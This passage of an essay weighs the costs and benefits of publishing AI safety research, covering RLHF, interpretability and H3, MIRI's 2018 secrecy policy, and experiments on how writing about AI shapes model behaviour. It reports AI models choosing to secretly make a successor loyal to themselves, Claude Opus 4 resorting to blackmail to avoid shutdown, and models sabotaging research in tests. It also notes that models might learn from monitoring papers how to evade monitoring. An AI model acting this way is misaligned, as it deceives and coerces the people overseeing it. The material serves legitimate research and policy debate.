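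Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for many more people to use, and because the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

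Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are all estimates, and the later evidence was ambiguous. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in early 2023, Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

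RLHF supports the claim that safety research can help make AI more profitable, but it is a poor example of harm from publication. OpenAI's own staff did the work, so OpenAI would have had the method even if it had never been published. Habryka himself remarked that before ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If he was right, competitors had been able to read about the method for years and adopted it only after they saw its value in a product. A safety researcher who wanted to avoid that outcome should have been more concerned about who employed the team than about whether the paper was published.

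### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability research provides a clearer test, because here outsiders used a published result. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head helps the model to continue "Mrs" with "Dalloway". The researchers argued that induction heads explain most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

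Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to improve a rival to the transformer, the state-space model. The computation that attention needs grows with the square of the length of the text. State-space models carry forward a running summary instead, so they need much less computation on long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested both designs. In one task, based on the work on induction heads, a model saw a special symbol followed by a letter, and had to recall the letter when the symbol came up again at the end. Transformers scored 100%, and two existing state-space designs scored 36% and 7%. They then designed a new layer, H3, that could remember what followed a symbol and compare symbols across the text, and it also scored 100%.

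H3 also improved on real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model (about 125 million parameters) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| S4D, an existing state-space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another existing one | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

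The hybrid of H3 and attention beat the Transformer, but a hybrid made from Gated State Spaces, which had scored 7% on the recall test, did almost as well. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage at this size came from putting two attention layers back in, and little came from the idea borrowed from interpretability. Fu and colleagues went on to build hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

Forum users noticed the connection, and *Interpretability externalities case study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. A later design called Hyena also drew on the induction-head work. One commenter answered that, as far as they knew, no capabilities gain inspired by interpretability had survived in the largest models. Another replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey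 of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modelling. It also traces later software for running such models efficiently to FlashConv, which the H3 paper also introduced. However, FlashConv made clever use of chip memory and had nothing to do with induction heads.

On a broader definition that includes any close study of what happens inside a model, interpretability has helped people build models, as one would expect from other kinds of engineering. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits the study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements", though it says much of this analysis was informal.

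In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no case in which an attempt to make a network easier to understand had directly made it more capable, and only two in which interpretability had clearly motivated capabilities work. They did not find this very reassuring. Interpretability had not helped alignment much either, probably because it was still primitive, and they expected better tools to help more with both. Most findings have little effect and a few have an enormous one, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm still knows almost nothing about the risk of publishing a sixth. They advised researchers to show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and to publish the rest widely. They considered a basic insight into how networks function riskier than a tool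 for detecting deception or another example of a known mechanism.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* also includes other researchers' views. Nanda wanted a large, thriving field that included academics, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard for it. Stephen Casper said that techniques for making models more interpretable usually make them perform worse, and that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Lucius Bushnaq expected that understanding AI well enough to align it would also make much more powerful AI possible, so he wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing secrets before they needed them. Commenters also disagreed. One would have recruited researchers through invited workshops instead of open publication, while another would withhold a specific dangerous finding but saw no reason for general caution about interpretability.

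Bushnaq's position is the hardest to answer from experience, because it concerns discoveries that nobody has made. The record supports publishing the kind of interpretability research that people do now, but it provides much less evidence about whether to publish a theory good enough to let somebody write a capable model by hand.

### Small groups and large companies

Companies now do most frontier AI research and keep many of the details private. In one respect, this makes it less useful for a small nonprofit to withhold its research, because many of the people who would have learned from it work at those companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a public research agenda written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and universities. If a nonprofit withholds an interpretability result today, a company team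 working from the same list of problems may well find it. The chance of rediscovery, a term in the inequality for deciding whether to publish, has therefore gone up.

But secrecy at the companies also makes publication one-sided, because a company can read everything outsiders publish and give them little in return. It also has the computers to try an idea at full scale. Outsiders would have good reason to keep quiet if so many of them didn't depend on each other's work. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch to study how training text affects behaviour. Geodesic Research, the small group that ran the project, relied on software, data and models that other organisations had released, and the researchers say the paper would not have existed without them. If those organisations had all kept their work private, this project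 would not have happened, but a company could still have run the same experiment privately.

AI systems did much of the routine work. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions, and six other models wrote nearly 15 million documents for the training data. This doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument. A developer with AI systems that can do research can more quickly rediscover a withheld idea or exploit a published one. A small safety group can also now attempt projects that once needed a large staff. The balance probably depends on computing power, which the companies have and the small groups mostly don't.

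Tice and colleagues also considered whether their own paper was a hazard, since somebody could use the method to make a model behave worse or to give it the values of "bad actors". They decided to publish because the harmful effect was small, because there were simpler ways to make a model misbehave, and because any method of shaping a model's values carries the second risk. This reasoning is more useful than a default of publishing or withholding, because a reader can check each of the three claims. By the same reasoning, the case for withholding is still strong when a result would give developers a large advantage, has no simple substitute, and is one that developers are unlikely to find soon.

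### Writing about AI as training data

A newer objection to publication is that language models may learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI. When a developer asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model has to predict how one would behave, and it may draw on stories, news and safety papers in which AI systems lie and seek power. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment. Publishing a vivid account of how AI could go wrong might therefore make that outcome slightly more likely. But in Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner described the problem as still "pretty hypothetical".

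Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and most mentions of sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, from the text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

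The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The invented documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions, but not those in another 1,503, which tested whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table gives the share of bad choices each model made before it was trained as a chatbot.

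| Training text | Scenarios in the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training text made the models choose better, so something in ordinary writing about AI does seem to make them choose worse. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the text, removing nearly everything about AI and a good deal of fiction. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of safety papers from that of science fiction such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* or newspaper articles about chatbots.

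The added stories of bad behaviour are closer to what worries safety writers, but they had surprisingly little effect. About 5.5 billion tokens of them, as much text as 370,000 long research papers at 15,000 tokens each, raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in matching scenarios and not at all in new ones. After further training as a chatbot, the model that had read these stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier to train away a behaviour that a model has learned to recognise.

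The good stories had a more lasting effect. After chatbot training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. All of these figures come from small models that picked between two written answers. A model can pick the right answer in this kind of test and still act differently when it has tools and a long task. The researchers also could not afford to repeat each training run, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

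Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis for a much larger model. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic then trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that in one scenario the stories cut the rate at which a model sabotaged cancer research from over 65% to around 45%, and that other methods brought further improvement. These results are good evidence that the right text helps, but weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because good examples could improve a model whatever had gone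 wrong with it.

### Filtering text or adding it

Developers can respond by removing harmful text from the training data or by adding helpful text, and so far adding looks better. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about AIs behaving well reduced bad choices far more than filtering did, and doing both was no better than adding alone. The stories often showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it. A model trained only on filtered text has seen few examples of such choices, so it has had little chance to learn what a good AI would do.

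Adding text could also improve an existing model without starting its training again, since the researchers got most of the benefit by inserting the stories in roughly the last tenth of training. The models lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability, though some of that may be chance. The kind of text matters more than how closely it resembles the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on situations very like the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment, whereas training on the stories and statements of principle did.

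Filtering may improve as developers get better at choosing what to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used predictions of which examples would cause misalignment to decide what to remove from the data for a later stage of training. On a multiple-choice test, this matched or beat the other methods for all four models. On a broader audit of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 with the uncleaned data, but the margins of error overlapped. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that no filter is likely to be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful behaviour. It proposes another method that adds text instead of removing it, by inserting short reflections on safety throughout the training data.

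Developers can apply either remedy themselves, which weakens the case for asking writers to keep quiet. Some people who publish scenarios about AI agree. They argue that one more story adds very little, and that if such stories do turn out to matter, a company can remove them from its training data far more easily than anyone can stop the world from discussing AI. A safety organisation can help by marking text that developers should exclude, but it has little reason to withhold a warning. Developers can also exclude papers on how to monitor AI systems, in case models learn from them how to evade monitoring.

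## Closed by default: MIRI's policy of 2018 and its results

MIRI put the case for silence into practice. In November 2018 Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit to safety.

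Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that even before the 2018 policy, MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the work involved no practical engineering. MIRI published it once it was satisfied, but from 2018 even a harmless result would stay private unless somebody could give a reason to release it.

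The policy applied mainly to research that MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network to improve its score. The alternative was meant to be about as widely applicable, but people could understand and direct it from the start. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares described these themes but kept the technical details private. He expected most outsiders to regard the work as academic, and said it would not be classifying images any time soon.

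### Deconfusion

MIRI wanted what it called deconfusion, rather than more reliable versions of existing AI systems. Soares explained deconfusion as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example that at ten he could not see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. At twenty he understood, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out. Once a few people have done the difficult thinking, others can learn the result without being as clever.

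Soares thought that AI researchers were still confused about words like "optimisation" and "aiming". Nobody needs to fear that the chess computer Deep Blue will take over the world, because it reasons only about a chessboard. The danger starts with systems that reason about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that meant. Hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits were reasoning about the real world, although their picture of it was badly wrong, which raises the question of why their picture counts when a chessboard doesn't. MIRI thought that researchers had to answer questions like this before they could even state the alignment problem precisely.

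Outsiders would have found MIRI's progress on deconfusion hard to judge even if it had published everything. Soares complained that no academic venue in AI would take a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less so. The new understanding also tends to sound obvious once somebody has put it into words.

### Five reasons for the policy

MIRI was in a hurry because Soares considered AGI a likely cause of catastrophe and did not know how much time was left. Writing papers takes researchers' time away from making new discoveries. He also believed that researchers had to resolve some confusions before they could resolve others, and that small groups had often made this kind of advance. If he was right, many outsiders working in parallel would have added little. However, an early mistake is especially damaging in such work because everything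 later depends on it, and outside readers may catch mistakes that a small group misses.

Soares did not think outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects but could pass on his understanding only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in three lines of mathematics, and most scientists could happily wait for those. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, and he would have had nothing to start from if Faraday had kept it private. Soares admitted that a few outsiders were trying to resolve the same confusions as MIRI and that losing their collaboration was a real loss. He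 invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers concentrate, though he counted this as a minor benefit. He said that people do not realise how much effort they spend imagining what others will think of their work until they have spent a long time in a closed room, having promised to share nothing. Start-up founders report something similar about developing a product in secret.

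His fourth reason was that he feared ideas about alignment would help people build more powerful AI. The earlier analogies of interval arithmetic and probability theory come from this argument. Suppose a program needs the square root of a number known only to lie between 3.9 and 4.1. Ordinary arithmetic takes the square root of 4 and gives 2, with no indication of the possible error. Interval arithmetic takes both bounds and returns two new ones, about 1.97 and 2.03, with a guarantee that the answer lies between them. The guarantee makes the program safer but no faster, so MIRI would want AI developers to adopt ideas of this kind.

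Probability theory is different because its use in machine learning was hard to foresee. Soares thought that a successful theory of how to direct AI might open up new lines of capabilities research in the same way. It is very hard to know what an idea will lead to in five or ten years, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time. He could therefore believe both that MIRI's ideas were of little use to anyone in 2018 and that they might one day be dangerous. But they would become dangerous only if other people spent years developing them, and hardly anybody wanted to read them.

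Soares conceded that this fear matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, was already close to producing AGI, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's abstract ideas into more powerful systems, and any effect the ideas had would come mostly from making deep learning systems safer. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that would be safe only if AGI was near. His argument from haste has the opposite weakness, since it matters most if AGI is near. A group unsure of the date can reasonably take both arguments seriously, but it cannot give both full weight.

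His final reason was that researchers think more freely if they can have an idea first and decide later whether it is safe to share. Soares and others at MIRI had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, including any that were only probably safe. He suspected that most of the deep insights they wanted were among the probably safe ideas. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would get out without a long and irritating process, and researchers reported that their discussions ranged more widely.

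This is some evidence, but it consists of impressions from people who already believed their ideas might be dangerous. It also supports a less strict rule than the one MIRI adopted. Researchers could speak just as freely if MIRI kept every discussion private, reviewed the results afterwards and published whatever it judged harmless. To justify keeping harmless results private too, MIRI needed its other arguments, especially the one that writing up results takes time.

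### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder.

| Cost | How it arises | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | MIRI and possible recruits get fewer chances to try working together | MIRI would work hard to make up for some of it |
| Helping other researchers | Outsiders do not hear of useful ideas as they arise | He was not very worried |
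| Feedback | Visitors and scholars elsewhere see less of the work | MIRI would probably bear the full cost |
| Funding | Donors find it harder to tell whether the work deserves support | MIRI would probably bear the full cost |
| Overhead | Privacy takes organisation and has social costs | MIRI would probably bear the full cost |

He called these drawbacks substantial and said they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI was less short of money, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million, so secrecy did not drive away every large donor.

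MIRI's leaders had also come to feel that outreach was not their comparative advantage. Soares thought most activity motivated by AI safety already went into persuading people or building the field, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the central problem. It still did some outreach to find staff. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris answered questions about a job that combined undisclosed research with recruiting. MIRI later reversed its priorities, and one reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could make the change.

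Overall, Soares predicted that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

### Reactions in 2018

Axios called the policy the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that somebody had taken the step, "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. OpenAI was still early in deciding what to keep private, but it had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

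One reader on LessWrong thought the policy very bad for outreach and for building a field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. A student planning a dissertation on ways to limit an AI's impact understood MIRI's reasons, but expected to be frustrated if the work turned out to duplicate something MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were probably reading its published work now to find out whether they were suited to it. The reader suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, since anyone dedicated enough would read them.

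Another comment was in favour of having several independent teams, because one team may miss a fatal flaw but all of them are unlikely to miss the same one. Closed teams lose much of this benefit because they can't point out flaws in work they haven't seen.

### The verdict of December 2020

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the research it had begun in 2017, but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

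Soares did not know why the research had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He did not name secrecy as a possible cause. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

He had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed up the research, but in 2020 one of his main complaints was that the research was too slow. The slow progress seems to count against his prediction but does not refute it, because the work might have gone even more slowly in public.

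MIRI did release other research. In 2020 it named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe an agent, such as a person or a robot, without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is about how to reason when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. Both came from projects that ran alongside the main one, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. One researcher with MIRI funding reported that the policy had no direct effect on them, and that they published the vast majority of their work when they had time to write it up.

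The 2020 announcement did not explain in technical detail what MIRI had tried or where it had gone wrong. Soares described the failed project only in general terms, as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Anyone making a similar attempt could therefore repeat the same mistakes. Several people at MIRI still hoped to revive the project, which gave them a reason to keep the details private. But secrecy is usually harder to justify for a failed approach than for a successful one, because a developer has less to gain from the details and publishing them could keep other safety researchers from wasting years on the same approach.

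### What the failure can tell us

Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by depriving MIRI of criticism, as Kantrowitz would have predicted for such an ambitious project. MIRI had expected less feedback. If the underlying theory was wrong, an outside mathematician might have noticed in the first year. Outsiders who could see the software might at least have helped Soares decide which of his three explanations was right.

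The policy may also have hidden weak results. Between 2018 and 2020, outsiders could not easily tell whether MIRI was making slow progress or none, so donors struggled to decide whether to keep supporting it. MIRI deserves some credit for admitting the failure when few outsiders could have discovered it. It also told supporters that it would not hold a formal fundraiser that winter, because it wanted firmer plans before asking them for money.

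Or perhaps nobody could have solved the problem in the time available, in public or in private. The rest of the field published much more, but MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from it, so by their standards open research had not succeeded either. But the other researchers were pursuing different ideas, and MIRI's leaders had chosen their own direction partly because they already thought most of the alternatives unpromising.

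Comparing MIRI before and after the policy does not help much in judging the effect of secrecy, because too much else changed at about the same time. MIRI moved from mainly mathematical work to writing software, took up new research questions and began hiring engineers from a wider range of backgrounds. Isolating that effect would require similar teams to work on the same problem under different disclosure rules, with more than one pair of teams to rule out luck.

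The main benefit MIRI wanted from secrecy is even harder to observe. If the policy stopped a dangerous idea from spreading, outsiders would have seen neither the idea nor the harm it might have caused. Since the project failed, it probably produced little that would have helped other developers, though an idea that doesn't help control AI could still help make it more powerful. Clark had hoped that the policy would generate data, but outsiders mostly have Soares's summary of how the research went, which they can't check without seeing the research.

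### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares's argument about thinking freely assumes that researchers can talk to each other. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, later described this as difficult there. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) reports that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI.) She left before Soares announced the policy, so her account covers the earlier period, when MIRI began its closed projects.

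Taylor recalls that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit to having a secret project. Researchers were supposed to speak to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalls that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, saying that open discussion of the subject would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

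The reported objection to the forecast goes well beyond the 2018 policy. Publishing a date could at most have drawn attention to AGI or encouraged people to work on it, since a date doesn't tell anyone how to build it. Soares had justified secrecy about research results, where the danger is that someone will develop an idea further. If Taylor's account is right, the same caution had spread to an ordinary opinion about the future, which the public would have had good reason to hear.

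In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor argued that MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. She said that people constantly urged her to consider the harm that publishing might do, but not the good it might do or the harm that concealment might cause. In terms of the inequality for deciding whether to publish, they were asking her to estimate H and leave out B. She also objected that MIRI withheld the information that staff and donors needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified. This is a serious problem for any closed organisation, because its members cannot tell whether the reasons they are not allowed to hear are good.

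Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on several points. He remembered that they had regularly misunderstood each other before she left. They disagreed, for example, about a conversation on how close AGI was. Taylor had taken him to mean that the necessary ideas probably already existed, that he knew what they were, and that he was keeping them from her because they were too dangerous. Soares explained that he had said only that, for all anyone knew, somebody might already have published them. Taylor corrected her account, but still thought her original interpretation was reasonable. Misunderstandings like this are easier in a secretive workplace, where people can't tell whether a colleague who withholds details has made a discovery or is only guessing.

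They also remembered the rule about colleagues differently. Soares recalled that the researchers themselves had wanted to do closed work but could not agree on whether a project could hide its results, its general direction or even the names of the people on it. He said he had told them to come to him with any trouble because he wanted them to stop arguing about privacy and get back to research. Taylor remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and objecting to it. She accepted that MIRI might have changed it afterwards and that not everyone remembered it. Both recalled that privacy between colleagues had become an issue, but their accounts don't establish how strict the rule was or how long it lasted.

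Other readers defended restrictions of this kind. Military and intelligence organisations routinely limit secrets to the people who need them for their work, and may not even let staff mention that a project exists. Even trustworthy staff then have less to reveal by accident. A policy may also have to be in place before anyone makes a dangerous discovery, because afterwards could be too late. Taylor answered that the rule she described protected very little, since it hid only who was working on a secret project. MIRI, she said, could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

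This answer is persuasive for a small research group. An intelligence agency has thousands of employees and has to assume that some of them are spies, whereas MIRI's researchers were a few people trying to solve the same problem. Kosoy accepted that some secrets might have to be limited to certain staff, but still called the internal secrecy the most worrying part of Taylor's account and the rule very extreme. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes an alternative that MIRI might have offered, a central organisation where the best researchers could share ideas freely with each other without spreading them to everyone, and judges that MIRI had not lived up to that potential.

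MIRI's researchers continued to argue about privacy after the 2017 project failed. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa describes a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022. The team worried that sharing its ideas might carry a 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities research, whether or not the project succeeded. If success would do as much good as that help would do harm, sharing would be justified only if the team had a better than 15% chance of success, and inexperienced researchers might not have one. But one member pointed out how hard it is to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in questions like this, and thought that Soares's reliance on his own judgement had distorted the team's discussions of the risk. This member wanted the project to become less private over time, because the team now had specific research directions and needed other people's opinions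 on them.

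## How outsiders can judge work and warnings they cannot check

After 2018, most of MIRI's donors could not read the research they were paying for, and they had to rely on MIRI to tell them that the main project had failed. The public is in a similar position when experts warn that AI could help someone make a biological weapon but withhold the details.

Epistemic transparency means giving outsiders enough reasoning and evidence to check a claim for themselves and discover if it is wrong. An organisation can do this without publishing everything. A company that claims its model refuses dangerous requests can report how many requests it tried, who wrote them and how often the model complied, and still keep the requests private. Publishing a lot does not guarantee transparency either, because a report with a hundred footnotes is no easier to check than a bare assertion if the footnotes lead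 to other reports that assert the same thing.

### Larks's dilemma

A month after MIRI announced its policy, a pseudonymous analyst called Larks published a review of AI safety organisations for donors. Larks compared what each organisation had produced in 2018 with its budget, much as a securities analyst compares companies. This was awkward in MIRI's case because it had published almost nothing in 2018 and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

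Larks saw a dilemma for donors. If they fund any group that says its work is important and too dangerous to show, charlatans can exploit them. If they refuse, a group that needs money has to publish to get it, so donors are rewarding researchers for revealing hazards. Larks did not want to put that pressure on MIRI, and thought no other group was clearly better placed to do secret research if somebody had to do it. But a group might also stay silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong. Self-deception is especially hard to detect, since researchers who have fooled themselves will vouch for their work sincerely.

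Larks also knew of something MIRI had withheld in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten about it. Outsiders won't ask whether an organisation still needs to withhold something they don't know about.

Among several remedies, Larks considered having donors fund secret work only by people of impeccable character, whose moral code the donors understood and trusted. Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Even if they did, good character would protect donors from fraud but not from honest researchers pursuing a bad idea.

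Large donors could instead become insiders, read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not made it public. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI perhaps came closest. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a two-year grant of $2,652,500, awarded three months after the policy. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy set the amount by averaging the votes of a small committee of its staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations. The grant raised Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy later used the same committee to set a grant of $7,703,750.

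A small donor could reasonably take some encouragement from these grants. But an average vote doesn't show whether the committee members agreed, or how much of the closed research any of them had read. The people who know an organisation well enough to judge it are often its friends and former colleagues. The donor still has to decide whether to trust the committee, even if they no longer have to judge MIRI directly. They would also have to trust any outside reviewers paid to read the work in confidence, though this would be easier if the reviewers had no ties to the organisation.

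Larks also wondered whether donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing but keep hazardous ideas to themselves. Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI shows how slow and uncertain such disclosure can be. She published it about four years after she left, and she and Soares remembered important points differently. An employee who decides alone what is safe to leak may also misjudge it, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. And if a project is merely going badly, employees have no wrongdoing to expose.

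### What a donor can learn from silence

A simple calculation shows how much a closed policy costs a donor. The numbers in it are invented. A donor thinks a research group is 30% likely to be productive. An unproductive group never publishes anything. A productive group has some chance, s, of publishing nothing in a given year. If the group publishes nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

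P(productive, given silence) = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7)

Under an open policy, a productive group would publish most years, so s might be 10%. The donor's estimate then falls from 30% to about 4% after one silent year. Under a closed policy, s might be 90%, and the estimate barely changes. The last column assumes that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next.

| Policy | Chance that a productive group is silent for a year | Estimate after one silent year | Estimate after three |
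|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Closed | 90% | 28% | 24% |

Under the closed policy, the group would have to stay silent for about 22 years before the donor's estimate fell to 4%. Silence from a closed group is therefore weak evidence that it is unproductive, which protects productive groups from unfair suspicion but also lets unproductive ones escape suspicion they deserve.

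The example starts after the group has chosen its policy, but the choice itself may be evidence of whether the group is productive. If unproductive groups were twice as likely as productive ones to close their research, the decision to close would lower the estimated chance that the group is productive from 30% to about 18%. MIRI's donors had some reason to worry less about this, because they could look at the mathematics it had published before 2018. But good mathematics is weaker evidence about a group that has moved on to writing software.

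A closed group can give outsiders some evidence about its work without releasing its results. It can say what it expects to achieve by a certain date and later report whether it did. Outsiders still have to trust the report, but they have more reason to believe a group that sometimes reports failure. MIRI's admission of failure in 2020 should have made donors more willing to believe its later reports of progress.

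### The warning about biological weapons

Donors who aren't convinced by a warning can keep their money, but if it leads to a law, that law affects everyone, including people who never accepted the warning. In 2023 several organisations warned that language models might help people without scientific training make biological weapons. Some argued that developers should therefore not let the public download the most capable models, since nobody can recall a model once people have copies.

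In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn tested this warning by reading every source on biological risk cited in a well-known policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The paper's argument needed evidence that models provide help people could not easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that a lack of such help is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn pointed out that the main obstacle to making atomic bombs is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

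1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user more than the internet alone. It described the effect as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Congress that models might be able to fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. But Anthropic did not publish the data, so readers could not find out how large the effect was or whether the experts had spent as long looking for the same information online. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence", but not a sound basis for policy.

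The rest of the evidence depended largely on one experiment, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. It had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it could not show that the chatbots made anything easier. Other policy papers cited it anyway. A newer study also lacked such a group. One of its authors later agreed that it did not show that current models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, and said the researchers were mainly worried about future models.

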